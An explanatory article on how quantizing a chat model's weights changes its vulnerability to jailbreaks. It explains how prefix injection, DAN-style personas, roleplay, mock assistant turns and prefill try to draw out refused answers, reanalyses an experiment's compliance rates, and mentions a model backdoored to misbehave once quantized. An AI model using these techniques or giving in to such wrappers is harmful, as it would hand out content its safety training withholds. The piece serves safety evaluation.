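# How quantization changes the susceptibility of language models to jailbreak prompts

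## Quantization, refusal and the main families of jailbreak prompt

Quantization stores a trained neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in fewer bits than the version its developers released. A large language model has billions of weights, and developers usually release them at 16 bits each. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, the documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists file sizes of 14.96 GiB at 16 bits, 4.58 GiB in a common 4-bit format and 2.95 GiB in a 2-bit one. People who run open models on their own machines mostly use quantized copies because the smaller files fit in the memory of a laptop or a cheap graphics card.

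Quantization introduces small rounding errors into a model's weights, and the errors grow as the number of bits per weight falls. At 4 bits a model usually keeps most of its measured ability. Developers also use safety training to teach chat models to decline harmful requests, and that behaviour depends on the same rounded weights. Users can try to get past a refusal by rewriting the request as a jailbreak, a prompt designed to draw out an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. The wording of the prompt and the precision of the weights can therefore both affect whether a harmful request succeeds, and it is an open question whether a given kind of jailbreak becomes more or less effective at lower precision.

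Audits disagree even about how quantization affects refusal in general. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites some in which low-bit copies refuse less, some that found little change at 4 bits, and some in which models refuse more.

### Rounding to a grid

The simplest quantizers work on a short block of weights at a time. They find the smallest and the largest weight in the block and lay an evenly spaced grid between the two. With b bits the grid has 2^b points, so the spacing between them, the scale, is

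s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1).

Each weight w becomes a whole number, q = round((w − min) / s). When the model runs, the software recovers an approximate weight, ŵ = min + s × q. The file stores the whole numbers, plus one scale (s) and one offset (here the minimum, min) for each block. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the equivalent rule for the formats of llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models locally. Some of those formats drop the offset and centre the grid on zero.

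If a block of six weights runs from −0.60 to 0.90, its range is 1.5, so the quantization step is about 0.0059 at 8 bits, 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.5 at 2 bits.

| Original | 8 bits | Error | 4 bits | Error | 2 bits | Error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.60 | −0.6000 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 |
| −0.22 | −0.2176 | +0.0024 | −0.20 | +0.02 | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| 0.04 | 0.0412 | +0.0012 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
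| 0.31 | 0.3118 | +0.0018 | 0.30 | −0.01 | 0.40 | +0.09 |
| 0.66 | 0.6588 | −0.0012 | 0.70 | +0.04 | 0.90 | +0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.9000 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

At 8 bits, no weight in the block changes by more than 0.0024, and at 4 bits the largest error is 0.04. At 2 bits only four values remain, so 0.66 and 0.90 become the same number and 0.04 changes sign.

Kurt gives the usual first-order model of this error, which treats it as uniform within half a step on either side of zero. Its variance is then s²/12, where s is the step size, and roughly quadruples for each bit removed. The approximation suits fine grids better than coarse ones. In the block above, going from 4 bits to 2 makes the step five times wider, so the modelled variance grows 25-fold, compared with 16-fold if it quadrupled per bit. In either case, most of the absolute increase in error comes from removing the last few bits,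 so there is no reason to expect refusal, or anything else, to change linearly with bits per weight.

Block size also affects rounding error. If the largest weight in the example were 3.0 instead of 0.90, the 4-bit step would widen from 0.1 to 0.24, and the other weights would have larger errors on average. With shorter blocks, an outlier affects fewer weights, but there are more scales to store.

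### Counting bits per weight

Those scales take up space, so a "4-bit" model uses more than 4 bits per weight. Suppose each block holds 64 weights at 4 bits, with a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset. That makes 64 × 4 + 32 = 288 bits for 64 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight. Kaya's main 4-bit builds use this layout, which is the default in mlx-lm, a library for running models on Apple hardware. Halving the block to 32 weights doubles the overhead per weight, bringing the total to 5.0 bits per weight.

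The k-quants, the most popular formats in llama.cpp's GGUF file type, save space by quantizing the scales as well. Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, publishes a type file with the exact layouts. In Q4_K, a super-block of 256 weights contains eight blocks of 32. The weights take 128 bytes, the eight scales and eight minimums take 12 bytes at 6 bits each, and two 16-bit numbers that convert the scales and minimums back to real values take 4 bytes. The total is 144 bytes, or 1,152 bits, which again comes to 4.5 bits per weight. Q8_0 is simpler. It stores each block of 32 weights at 8 bits per weight with one 16-bit scale, which comes to 8.5 bits per weight.

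A file named after one of these types also contains weights stored in other types. According to *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025), the suffixes S, M and L (small, medium, large) mark how many layers get a more precise type than the name suggests. The bits per weight of a whole file therefore differ from those of its main block type, and both differ from the round figures that studies often quote. The table compares the bits per weight calculated from the type file with llama.cpp's whole-file values for Llama 3.1 8B and the nominal values in Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), an unreviewed report on quantization and safety from a consumer-hardware research programme.

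| Format | Main block type | Whole file, Llama 3.1 8B | Nominal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 8.50 | 8.0 |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 6.56 | 6.5 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.50 | 5.70 | 5.5 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.50 | 4.89 | 4.85 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.44 | 3.64 | 3.5 |
| Q2_K | 2.63 | 3.16 | 2.5 |

Estimates of how much harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, changes per bit are comparable between studies only if both counted bits in the same way. If harmful compliance rose by 30 percentage points between Q4_K_M and Q2_K, the slope would be about 13 points per bit on the nominal scale, where the two formats lie 2.35 bits apart, and about 17 points per bit on the whole-file scale, where they lie 1.74 bits apart. The bit count also depends on the model. Kaya measured Q4_K_M at 5.00 bits per weight in models of 3 to 4 billion weights, while Kurt puts it at roughly 4.5.

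### How k-quants, AWQ and GPTQ choose their values

A grid that spans a block's minimum and maximum weights is workable but seldom the best. A slightly narrower grid may clip an extreme weight but bring many others closer to their true values. Quantizers differ mainly in their criterion for the best grid and the data used to evaluate it.

K-quants use only the weights. Egashira and colleagues, who reconstructed the algorithm from llama.cpp's source code, describe a search within each small block. The search starts from the simple grid, then repeatedly perturbs the scale, rounds the weights to the new grid, and solves a weighted least-squares problem for the scale and minimum that best fit the rounded values. In Q2_K, each weight's importance in that problem is its own square, so large weights count for more. After the search, k-quants round the scales and minimums, and then round the weights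 again. The 3-bit and 6-bit types use a scale without a minimum. Q8_0 skips the search and rounds straight to its grid, although people usually rank it above the k-quants in the same list.

llama.cpp can also take an importance matrix, a file of statistics that the user collects by running sample text through the model, and its documentation highly recommends one. Two people can therefore publish files that share the name Q4_K_M and the same bits per weight, one built with such a matrix and one without, whose rounding errors differ. Each is a separate build and may need a separate safety test.

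AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) and GPTQ always need sample text, called calibration data. According to Banterhearts' summary, AWQ is based on the observation that a small fraction of the weights matters far more than the rest, and that the size of the activations, the intermediate values passing through the network, shows which ones. It sets a scale for each channel so that those weights lose less to rounding and others lose more. GPTQ rounds one weight at a time. After each one, it uses second-derivative information to adjust the weights it has not yet rounded, cancelling as much of the resulting error in the layer's output as possible. Most users run both at 4 bits. Banterhearts used groups of 128 weights and listed the result as about 4.0 bits per weight, though a 16-bit scale for each group would alone raise that to 4.125.

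Neither method's objective has a term for refusal, so if the calibration text contains no harmful requests, nothing rewards preserving the model's behaviour on them. Banterhearts describes k-quants, by contrast, as compressing each block uniformly, and conjectures that this may spare refusal behaviour. The description is loose, since the search that Egashira and colleagues document favours large weights. A narrower version may still hold: k-quants built without an importance matrix do not favour the weights that happen to matter on a particular sample of text.

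All of this concerns ordinary quantization of a model trained without malicious intent. Egashira and colleagues demonstrate a different threat, in which an attacker trains a model to behave well at full precision and misbehave once someone else quantizes it.

### What each kind of prompt adds to the request

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a prompt P, which asks for something the model was trained to avoid, by submitting a modified prompt P′. It sorts the outcomes into refusals, on-topic answers, and unclear cases in which the model misunderstood or went off topic. The unclear category matters for heavily quantized models, whose replies can be too garbled to count as refusal or compliance.

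A direct request is P alone, and it serves as the comparison condition. If compliance with direct requests rises at low precision, refusal has weakened generally, and quantization amplifies a jailbreak family only to the extent that compliance with that family's prompts rises more.

Prefix injection tells the model to begin its reply with a phrase that sounds harmless but implies agreement. The harmful request follows, and the model writes the opening itself. In Wei and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, the attack depended on the content of the phrase. When they replaced it with a bare greeting, GPT-4 no longer produced the harmful answers that the original attack had elicited.

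A DAN-style prompt (for "Do Anything Now") assigns the model a persona that supposedly has no restrictions. It is long and consists mostly of rules about how the persona behaves and what it must never refuse. Wei and colleagues point out that the widely shared original also required each answer to begin with a tag containing the persona's name. A DAN prompt therefore usually includes a weak form of prefix injection, so the two families overlap even when a study reports them separately.

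Roleplay prompts move the request into fiction. The user asks for a scene, a script or a speech in which a character would say the harmful content. Wei and colleagues mention roleplay only in passing and give DAN as an example, which fits the ordinary meaning of the word. But in a DAN prompt the user tells the model that its own rules have changed, while in a roleplay prompt the user can leave those rules alone and claim that they don't apply because nobody in the real world is asking.

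Real prompts mix these families. For example, a prompt can ask a persona to narrate a story that opens with a prescribed line. Comparisons between families mean little until someone decides how to classify such prompts.

### Three different things called a "prefix" attack

Papers use "prefix" for three techniques that differ in who writes the first words of the model's reply. Understanding this difference requires some background on how chat models receive text.

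A chat model reads a conversation as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. A chat template adds markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model is trained to treat the text after the assistant marker as its own.

In prefix injection, the user's message tells the model to begin its reply with an affirmative phrase. The assistant's turn starts empty, so the model can refuse at the first token. Anyone with a chat window can try this attack. Wei and colleagues assumed an attacker with only that access, who could not see the weights, change the system prompt or alter the message history.

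A mock assistant turn also sits in the user's message. The user types what looks like a transcript, ending with an assistant label and the unfinished start of a cooperative answer. A well-built template still wraps the whole text in user markers, so the real assistant turn again starts empty, and the model may or may not continue the fake answer. But if the software converts typed copies of the special markers into real ones, the fake turn becomes indistinguishable from a genuine one.

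In true assistant prefill, whoever controls the input format writes the first tokens of the assistant's reply, and the model continues from them, so it can refuse only partway through. Kaya inserts the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, taken from a copy of the same model that no longer refuses, so that every build of that model continues from identical text. Kaya also tried a short generic opening. Anyone who has a model's weights can use prefill but, as Kaya remarks, can also remove the safety training directly. Prefill is therefore more useful for testing how firmly a model refuses than as a realistic attack on a local copy.

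A result for one jailbreak technique does not carry over to the others. For example, a study of true prefill might find that a quantized model is more vulnerable to "prefix attacks", but the model may not be any easier to jailbreak for users typing into a chat window.

### Why models refuse, and what should happen at low precision

There are at least three accounts of what a refusal consists of. All three come from work on unquantized models, so the predictions below about low-precision models are inferences that depend on extra assumptions.

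Chat models are trained to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and Wei and colleagues argue that a jailbreak sets these objectives against one another. Prefix injection tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable opening. That instruction is harmless, and training penalises refusing harmless instructions, so the model obeys. A refusal after such an opening would be unusual in ordinary text, so the model goes on to answer. Wei and colleagues tested the role of instructions with a second attack, which forbids the usual phrases of refusal. When they inverted its rules to invite apologies instead of banning them, GPT-4 gave no harmful answer to any prompt in the set.

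The effect of rounding depends on whether it damages instruction-following or safe behaviour more. Safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than pretraining, which may make safe behaviour more fragile. If so, prompts that rely on instruction-following should become more effective, because the model would still obey an order to adopt a persona or open with agreement but would be less likely to refuse. Compliance with DAN-style prompts and prefix injection would then rise faster than compliance with direct requests.

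If instruction following decays just as quickly, the ranking changes. DAN should fail early because it requires the model to follow many rules throughout the reply. Prefix injection should keep working longer because the model only has to follow one short instruction once. Roleplay probably falls in between, since it requires a sustained fiction but few explicit rules.

Kurt's benchmarks suggest which branch is more likely. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 78.93 at 16 bits, 73.89 at Q3_K_S and 79.14 at Q3_K_L, the largest 3-bit variant. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell further at Q3_K_S, from 77.63 to 68.31. So at 3 bits this model keeps most of the ability to follow instructions that a jailbreak relies on. Kurt did not test Q2_K, where a collapse would be more likely, and an 8-billion-weight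 model may tolerate quantization better than the 1-billion-weight models used in many safety audits.

Wei and colleagues also described a second weakness, mismatched generalization, in which safety training fails on kinds of input it never covered even though the model understands them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates both weaknesses and adds that safety training tends to overfit the attack patterns it contained. DAN has circulated since at least 2023 and was very likely among those patterns, so a recent model may refuse it at full precision because it has learned to recognise the wrapper. It is hard to predict from theory whether this learned defence survives rounding. If it does not, DAN's success rate would start low at full precision and rise steeply at low precision.

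The second account is that refusal depends on how the reply begins. Qi and colleagues (2025), whose finding Kaya summarises, reported that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens, so little stops a reply that has started cooperatively. A model picks each token by comparing scores. After a direct request, the first word of a refusal normally scores much higher than the alternatives, so small errors in the weights don't change the choice. If a wrapper around the request has narrowed that gap, the same errors can make the model start with a cooperative word instead.

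Under this account, prefix injection should be the family most sensitive to quantization, because the instruction and the model's tendency to refuse compete over the first token of the response, on which the rest depends. A DAN tag or the opening line of a story also takes the place where a refusal would normally begin, but it doesn't agree to the request, so those families should be less sensitive. Direct requests should be the least sensitive until the quantization grid becomes very coarse. However, rounding can shift the margin between refusing and complying in either direction, so a particular quantized build may be more likely to refuse.

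The prediction is less certain for true prefill. The tokens that usually decide whether the model refuses are already in place, so quantization can affect only its remaining tendency to turn back and refuse. Kaya made prefill the main test, reasoning that this tendency is weak and that its erosion should be easiest to detect there. But if a model already continues nearly every prefilled reply at full precision, quantization can hardly raise that rate, so a flat result across precisions would give no information about the model's robustness.

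At each layer, a model's activations form a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space of many dimensions. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found, again in Kaya's summary, that a single direction in this space mediates refusal. Roughly, the further the activations lie along it, the more likely the model is to refuse. Editing that direction out of the weights produces the kind of non-refusing copy that Kaya used to write compliant openings.

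If refusal depends on the same direction for every family of jailbreak prompt, quantization should shift all the families together, and wrappers would differ only in how close they had already brought the model to the threshold. Even so, equal shifts can produce unequal changes in compliance rates. Suppose rounding adds 1.0 to the log-odds of compliance for every prompt. A family with 2% compliance at full precision rises to about 5%, one at 30% to about 54%, and one at 95% to about 98%. The middle family gains about 24 percentage points and the other two about 3 each. Measured against direct requests that start at 2%, the middle family would show an amplification of about 21 points, even though rounding shifted the log-odds of both by the same amount.

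The direction could survive quantization even if the model uses it differently. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found it nearly unchanged in every quantized build probed, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the 16-bit original. Cosine similarity compares only where the direction points, so this result does not show how far a given prompt moves the activations along it.

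The accounts are compatible. A single direction could carry the decision to refuse, the decision could fall in the first few tokens, and competing instructions could tip it. But the accounts predict different results for prompts that start from the same rate of compliance. Suppose a DAN-style prompt and a prefix injection each succeed on 30% of requests at 16 bits, and the model is then quantized in steps. A common shift along one direction would change both rates by about the same amount. If instruction following degrades first, DAN should fall behind. If the opening tokens are most vulnerable, prefix injection should pull ahead.

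## Four prompt families on a seven-step precision ladder

Testing those predictions requires sending the same harmful requests, wrapped in each kind of prompt, to the same model at several precisions. Technical Report 134, from the Banterhearts project, appears to be the only published experiment that does this for all four prompt families. Banterhearts concluded that as precision falls, compliance rises fastest for prefix injection, followed by direct requests, DAN-style prompts and roleplay. The work has not been peer reviewed, and the project's own detailed tables do not support the ranking.

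### How the experiment worked

Banterhearts ran the experiment in March 2026 on four chat models: Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The number before "B" is the approximate number of weights in billions. The ladder had seven steps: the 16-bit original (FP16), Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M, Q4_K_M, Q3_K_S and Q2_K. Both 7B models started at Q8_0 because they would need about 14 GB at 16 bits and the project's laptop graphics card had 12 GB, so there were 26 builds instead of 28.

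The jailbreak test in Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026) uses 30 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. It presents each one as a direct request and in three jailbreak wrappers, so every build receives 120 prompts and the whole experiment yields 3,120 replies. Using the same behaviours throughout is a strength of the design, because no prompt family can look more effective as a result of getting easier requests. The models ran in Ollama, a program for running GGUF files locally, at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token.

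Each family had only one template, and the extended appendices to the *Conclusive Report 134-137* reproduce all of them. The "prefix injection" template is a short transcript in which the harmful request is followed by an assistant label and the unfinished start of a cooperative answer. It contains no instruction to begin with an agreeable phrase. Assuming Ollama wrapped the whole text in user markers as usual, the template is a mock assistant turn. The DAN-style template is a few sentences long and lacks the name tag that the widely shared original required. In the roleplay template, the model plays an expert in a novel and explains the harmful topic in character. The results therefore describe only these three wrappers, and other wordings from the same families might produce different results.

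Banterhearts scored the replies with about 15 text patterns that match common refusal phrases. A reply to a jailbreak prompt counts as a refusal if it matches any of them and as compliance otherwise. This rule has two weaknesses, both acknowledged in the appendices. It counts a reply as compliance if the model changes the subject without using a stock phrase, or if it gives a general, educational answer.

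### The published slopes and the published rates

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 137* (2026), a synthesis of this experiment and two others, gives one slope for each family, based on 780 replies apiece:

| Prompt family | Change in compliance rate per additional bit |
|---|---:|
| Prefix injection | −0.036 |
| Direct request | −0.030 |
| DAN-style | −0.024 |
| Roleplay | −0.021 |

A slope of −0.036 means that compliance rises by 3.6 percentage points for each bit removed. All four slopes are negative, but only prefix injection has a steeper slope than direct requests, so it is the only technique that shows any amplification. Banterhearts instead takes the four negative slopes as confirmation that quantization makes every technique more effective.

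The margin is 0.006 per bit. Q8_0 and Q2_K are 5.5 bits apart on the project's scale, so the margin between them is 3.3 percentage points, or one prompt in 30.

Rerunning the same test can change the results by more than that. In a follow-up study, Banterhearts retested the Q4_K_M builds of both Llama models with the same four families and 30 prompts in each. Six of the eight compliance rates changed, five by only one or two prompts, but roleplay on Llama 3B fell from 19 of 30 compliant replies to 10. Banterhearts suspects an anomaly in the original run.

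The synthesis also lists compliance rates for each model and prompt family at four of the seven precisions. The last column here is the change from Q8_0 to Q2_K, the widest range that all four models share.

| Model | Family | FP16 | Q8_0 | Q4_K_M | Q2_K | Change, in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Direct | 6.7% | 3.3% | 13.3% | 76.7% | +73.3 |
| | Prefix injection | 3.3% | 3.3% | 10.0% | 60.0% | +56.7 |
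| | DAN-style | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.0% | +70.0 |
| | Roleplay | 3.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 33.3% | +33.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Direct | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% | +16.7 |
| | Prefix injection | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | +6.7 |
| | DAN-style | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% | +3.3 |
| | Roleplay | 13.3% | 23.3% | 63.3% | 3.3% | −20.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Direct | – | 70.0% | 73.3% | 83.3% | +13.3 |
| | Prefix injection | – | 86.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | +6.7 |
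| | DAN-style | – | 66.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% | +10.0 |
| | Roleplay | – | 100.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% | −3.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Direct | – | 6.7% | 10.0% | 30.0% | +23.3 |
| | Prefix injection | – | 23.3% | 20.0% | 36.7% | +13.3 |
| | DAN-style | – | 6.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% | +10.0 |
| | Roleplay | – | 6.7% | 6.7% | 33.3% | +26.7 |

In all four models, compliance rose more for direct requests than for prefix injection. The average rise was 32 points for direct requests, 23 for DAN-style prompts, 21 for prefix injection and 9 for roleplay. Of the twelve combinations of model and wrapper, only roleplay on Qwen gained more than the direct request, and by only one prompt. Banterhearts nevertheless states that the order of the slopes is consistent across models.

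At Q2_K, Llama 1B accounts for most of the average rise. By the keyword rule, it complied with 23 of 30 direct requests, more than with any of the wrapped versions.

These rates do not show that direct requests are the most sensitive family. Most of the differences amount to only a few prompts. If prefix injection and direct requests were equally sensitive, all four models would still differ in the same direction by chance about one time in eight. But on Llama 1B at Q2_K, roleplay succeeded on 10 of the 30 prompts and the direct request on 23, a difference too large to attribute to the small sample. This is evidence against amplification, though Qwen shows no similar difference.

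### How a ranking can come from the mix of models

Prefix injection has the steepest published slope, even though compliance rose less for it than for direct requests in every model. The most likely explanation is that Banterhearts fitted one line through the builds of all four models. The two 7B models have no 16-bit build, so the only 16-bit points come from the Llama models, which refused nearly everything at that precision. Mistral, which complied with most requests at every precision, enters the data only at 8 bits and below. Average compliance therefore jumps between 16 and 8 bits because the set of models being averaged changes.

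If quantization had no effect and each model kept its Q8_0 compliance rate at every step, a single line through all 26 builds would still have a slope of −0.017 per bit for prefix injection and −0.012 for direct requests. That difference of 0.005 is nearly all of the published gap of 0.006. It arises because prefix injection works especially well on Mistral and fairly well on Qwen, the two models missing from the 16-bit end.

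Fitting the four published precisions both ways supports this reading, though the three missing precisions rule out an exact reconstruction.

| Prompt family | Published slope | One line through all builds | Separate line per model, averaged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prefix injection | −0.036 | −0.031 | −0.016 |
| Direct request | −0.030 | −0.032 | −0.027 |
| DAN-style | −0.024 | −0.028 | −0.018 |
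| Roleplay | −0.021 | −0.026 | −0.015 |

The single line comes closer to the published slope for every family, and the difference is greatest for prefix injection. Fitting a separate line for each model removes the effect of the changing mix. Direct requests then have the steepest slope, and no wrapper shows amplification.

### The DAN-style series for Llama 1B

The extended appendices give the compliance rates at all seven steps for one combination of model and family. The table adds a 95% Wilson interval to each rate, which is the range of underlying compliance rates reasonably compatible with the observed count out of 30. It also shows the rates predicted by a straight line fitted to all seven points.

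| Precision | Nominal bits per weight | Compliant replies | Rate | 95% interval | Straight-line fit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FP16 | 16.0 | 0 of 30 | 0.0% | 0–11% | −15% |
| Q8_0 | 8.0 | 0 of 30 | 0.0% | 0–11% | 12% |
| Q6_K | 6.5 | 1 of 30 | 3.3% | 1–17% | 17% |
| Q5_K_M | 5.5 | 2 of 30 | 6.7% | 2–21% | 20% |
| Q4_K_M | 4.85 | 0 of 30 | 0.0% | 0–11% | 22% |
| Q3_K_S | 3.5 | 10 of 30 | 33.3% | 19–51% | 27% |
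| Q2_K | 2.5 | 21 of 30 | 70.0% | 52–83% | 30% |

The fitted line has a slope of −0.034 per bit and describes the series badly. It predicts a compliance rate below zero at 16 bits, 22% at Q4_K_M, where the model never complied, and less than half the observed rate at Q2_K.

The slope also depends strongly on which steps are included. Without FP16 it is −0.117 per bit, more than three times as steep as with it. From FP16 to Q4_K_M it is −0.003, practically flat. FP16 has this much influence because it is 8 bits from the nearest step, while the other six steps lie within 5.5 bits. A model that loses nothing between 16 and 8 bits therefore gets a shallow slope, however sharply it fails at the lowest precisions. The 7B models have no FP16 build, so their slopes can't be compared with those of the Llama models.

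Llama 1B's compliance with DAN-style prompts was roughly flat from FP16 to Q4_K_M, then rose steeply. It complied with 3 of 150 prompts in total across these levels, and the small bump at Q6_K and Q5_K_M is well within chance. The rise starts between Q4_K_M, where no prompts succeeded, and Q3_K_S, where ten did, so all ten changes were in the same direction. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all ten would go the same way about once in 500 tries. Eleven more prompts succeeded at Q2_K than at Q3_K_S.

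Thirty prompts and seven steps are too few to determine the curve's exact shape. The data fit both a sudden threshold near 4 bits and a smooth S-shaped curve. The rate could even have been climbing slowly before Q4_K_M, since 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. Over the last step, the rate rises by 37 percentage points per bit on the nominal scale and by about twice that on llama.cpp's whole-file scale.

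The other families on Llama 1B appear to follow the same pattern, though only four precisions are published for each. Compliance stays at or below 13% through Q4_K_M and lies between 33% and 77% at Q2_K. This is roughly what we would expect from the rounding arithmetic. Slope per bit is therefore the wrong way to compare families here, because two families could have the same slope even if one begins to fail at Q4_K_M and the other at Q2_K. That difference matters to anyone choosing which file to download.

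### The models disagree with one another

No other model in the experiment follows Llama 1B closely, though Qwen comes nearest. Qwen's direct-request compliance stays at 10% or less through Q4_K_M, then reaches 30% at Q2_K. Mistral's compliance starts high and changes little. On Llama 3B, compliance with roleplay prompts rises from 13% at FP16 to 63% at Q4_K_M, then drops to 3% at Q2_K, so a straight-line fit would hide the rise and fall.

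Q4_K_M is also the lowest precision that the project's synthesis recommends for deployment, based on average scores across several safety tests. But for roleplay prompts on Llama 3B, it is the worst of the four published precisions. Even the rerun's lower figure of 33% is well above the 13% at FP16.

Banterhearts measures the disagreement between models with I², and reports a value of 99.9% for quantization. I² estimates how much of the variation in a set of results reflects real differences between the things studied, here the models, rather than sampling error. The figure compares only the two Llama models, and it uses an overall safety score that includes truthfulness and social bias as well as refusal. On that score, Llama 1B lost 35 points between FP16 and Q2_K, while Llama 3B gained 6. The two models do differ, but a percentage based on only two gives very little indication of how much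 a third would differ.

Banterhearts also found no significant difference in average sensitivity to quantization among the three developers' models (p = 0.137). Grouping by developer may be the wrong comparison, because the two Llama models moved in opposite directions. The project recommends testing each model separately. The average slopes for prompt families need similar caution, because the four models differ so much that an average describes none of them, and adding or dropping one model could change the ranking of the families.

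### What the keyword rule counts as compliance

All of these rates depend on the keyword rule. To check it, Banterhearts had a second language model, a judge, label the replies as refusing or complying. On AdvBench, a separate set of 100 plain harmful requests, the rule and the judge agreed 67.7% of the time, barely more than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.013.

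At FP16, kappa was exactly 0 and agreement was 71.5%, as happens when the judge calls every reply a refusal and the keyword rule calls 71.5% of them refusals. Kappa was 0 because the judge's labels didn't vary, not because a rater was guessing, which is what a kappa near zero often suggests. Consistent with this, Banterhearts reports judged refusal rates of 100% for both Llama models at FP16 in a later version of Technical Report 134. The disagreement therefore comes mostly from replies that the keyword rule counts as compliance and the judge counts as refusals.

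Banterhearts defends the keyword scores by arguing that the rule makes the same errors at every precision, so the errors cancel when two builds are compared. The later version gives refusal rates by both methods, so this claim can be checked. The rates combine the AdvBench requests with the jailbreak prompts, 220 in all.

| Model | Precision | Refusal by keywords | Refusal by judge | Gap, in points |
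|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B | Q8_0 | 23.6% | 91.3% | 68 |
| Mistral 7B | Q2_K | 12.3% | 82.9% | 71 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | FP16 | 93.6% | 100.0% | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q2_K | 36.8% | 97.7% | 61 |

The defence holds up fairly well for Mistral, where the gap is very large but nearly constant, so both methods show refusal dropping by about 10 points. For Llama 1B the gap grows tenfold, and refusal collapses when measured by keywords but barely changes when measured by the judge.

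Banterhearts states that Mistral complied with 87 to 100% of jailbreak prompts even at Q8_0, but in the project's own table that range covers only prefix injection and roleplay. The other two families are at 67% and 70%. Taken at face value, the two higher rates leave little room for an increase under quantization. Roleplay starts at 100% and cannot rise. Prefix injection can gain at most four prompts, and it gained two, while direct requests gained four. Those two gains are the same size on the log-odds scale, about 0.77, so the smaller rise in percentage points is not evidence that prefix injection is less sensitive. Even without Mistral, the published ranking does not hold, because direct requests still gained the most across the other three models.

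But the ceiling may not exist. If the judge's 91.3% refusal rate for Mistral at Q8_0 is correct, the model complied with about 19 of the 220 requests. Even if all 19 were jailbreak prompts, that would be 16% of the 120 jailbreak prompts, compared with 81% under the keyword rule. Banterhearts attributes the gap to polite or hedged refusals that the keyword patterns miss, and warns against judging Mistral by keywords alone.

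The same calculation casts more doubt on the results for Llama 1B, since the steep rise in the DAN-style series comes from this model. At Q2_K, the keyword rule counted 72 successful jailbreak prompts out of 120. At the judge's rate, there would be about five across all the families, so if the judge is right, there was hardly any rise.

The keyword method is especially open to doubt at Q2_K. Banterhearts found that Llama 1B's refusals became longer and more varied there, and that the share starting with its usual opening fell by 51 percentage points. A list of stock phrases will miss more refusals as their wording varies more. The method also counts garbled replies as compliance, though they contain neither a refusal nor any usable help. The two methods agreed least often at Q2_K, on 58% of AdvBench replies.

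The judge has problems too. For the Llama models it was an 8-bit build of Qwen 2.5 7B, which is no larger than some of the models under test. A judge that labels every reply at FP16 a refusal may often fail to recognise compliance, in which case it would also miss an increase. Banterhearts later switched to a larger judge, Gemma 3 12B, for the 7B models and compared its labels with those of Claude Sonnet 4. The two agreed on 86% of jailbreak replies. Claude was stricter and counted as compliance many answers with disclaimers that Gemma had labelled partial refusals. The extended appendices also give three examples of requests that Llama 1B refused at FP16 and began to answer at Q2_K, so at least some of the change looks genuine.

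The true rate of harmful compliance can't be known unless people read the replies, which Banterhearts lists as future work. It is probably lower than the 70% reported at Q2_K, perhaps much lower. Until then, that figure is best treated as the share of DAN-style prompts that drew no recognised refusal. The comparison between families is also uncertain, because wrappers change how a model phrases a refusal. A character in a story may decline in words that no pattern covers, or say "I cannot" while the rest of the scene supplies the answer.

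### Does roleplay weaken because the model loses the persona?

Roleplay has the shallowest published slope. The extended appendices suggest this is because heavily quantized models lose the coherence they need to keep up a persona. Banterhearts did not test this explanation, but it is plausible and resembles the prediction that prompts relying on sustained instruction-following should fail first.

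The published rates give the hypothesis mixed support at best. On Llama 1B at Q2_K, roleplay succeeded far less often than the direct request, as the hypothesis predicts. But the DAN-style prompt also assigns a persona, and it succeeded 21 times to roleplay's 10. If the model could no longer hold a character, both prompts should have become less effective. The gap is hard to explain by arguing that losing the DAN persona matters less, because a model that forgets either that persona or a character in a novel should be left with a plain harmful request, which Llama 1B at Q2_K mostly failed to refuse by the keyword count. On Qwen, roleplay gained 27 points, more than any other prompt family.

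The fall in Llama 3B's roleplay score, from 63% at Q4_K_M to 3% at Q2_K, looks like stronger evidence, but the model also appeared to become much more cautious about requests with no persona. By the keyword rule, it refused 47% of plain AdvBench requests at Q4_K_M and, working back from the combined figures, about 94% at Q2_K. Banterhearts suggests that the model had begun to refuse indiscriminately, or that garbled replies happened to match the refusal patterns. Either would lower the roleplay score without any loss of persona. However, compliance with the 30 direct requests in the jailbreak test rose slightly over the same range, from none to five.

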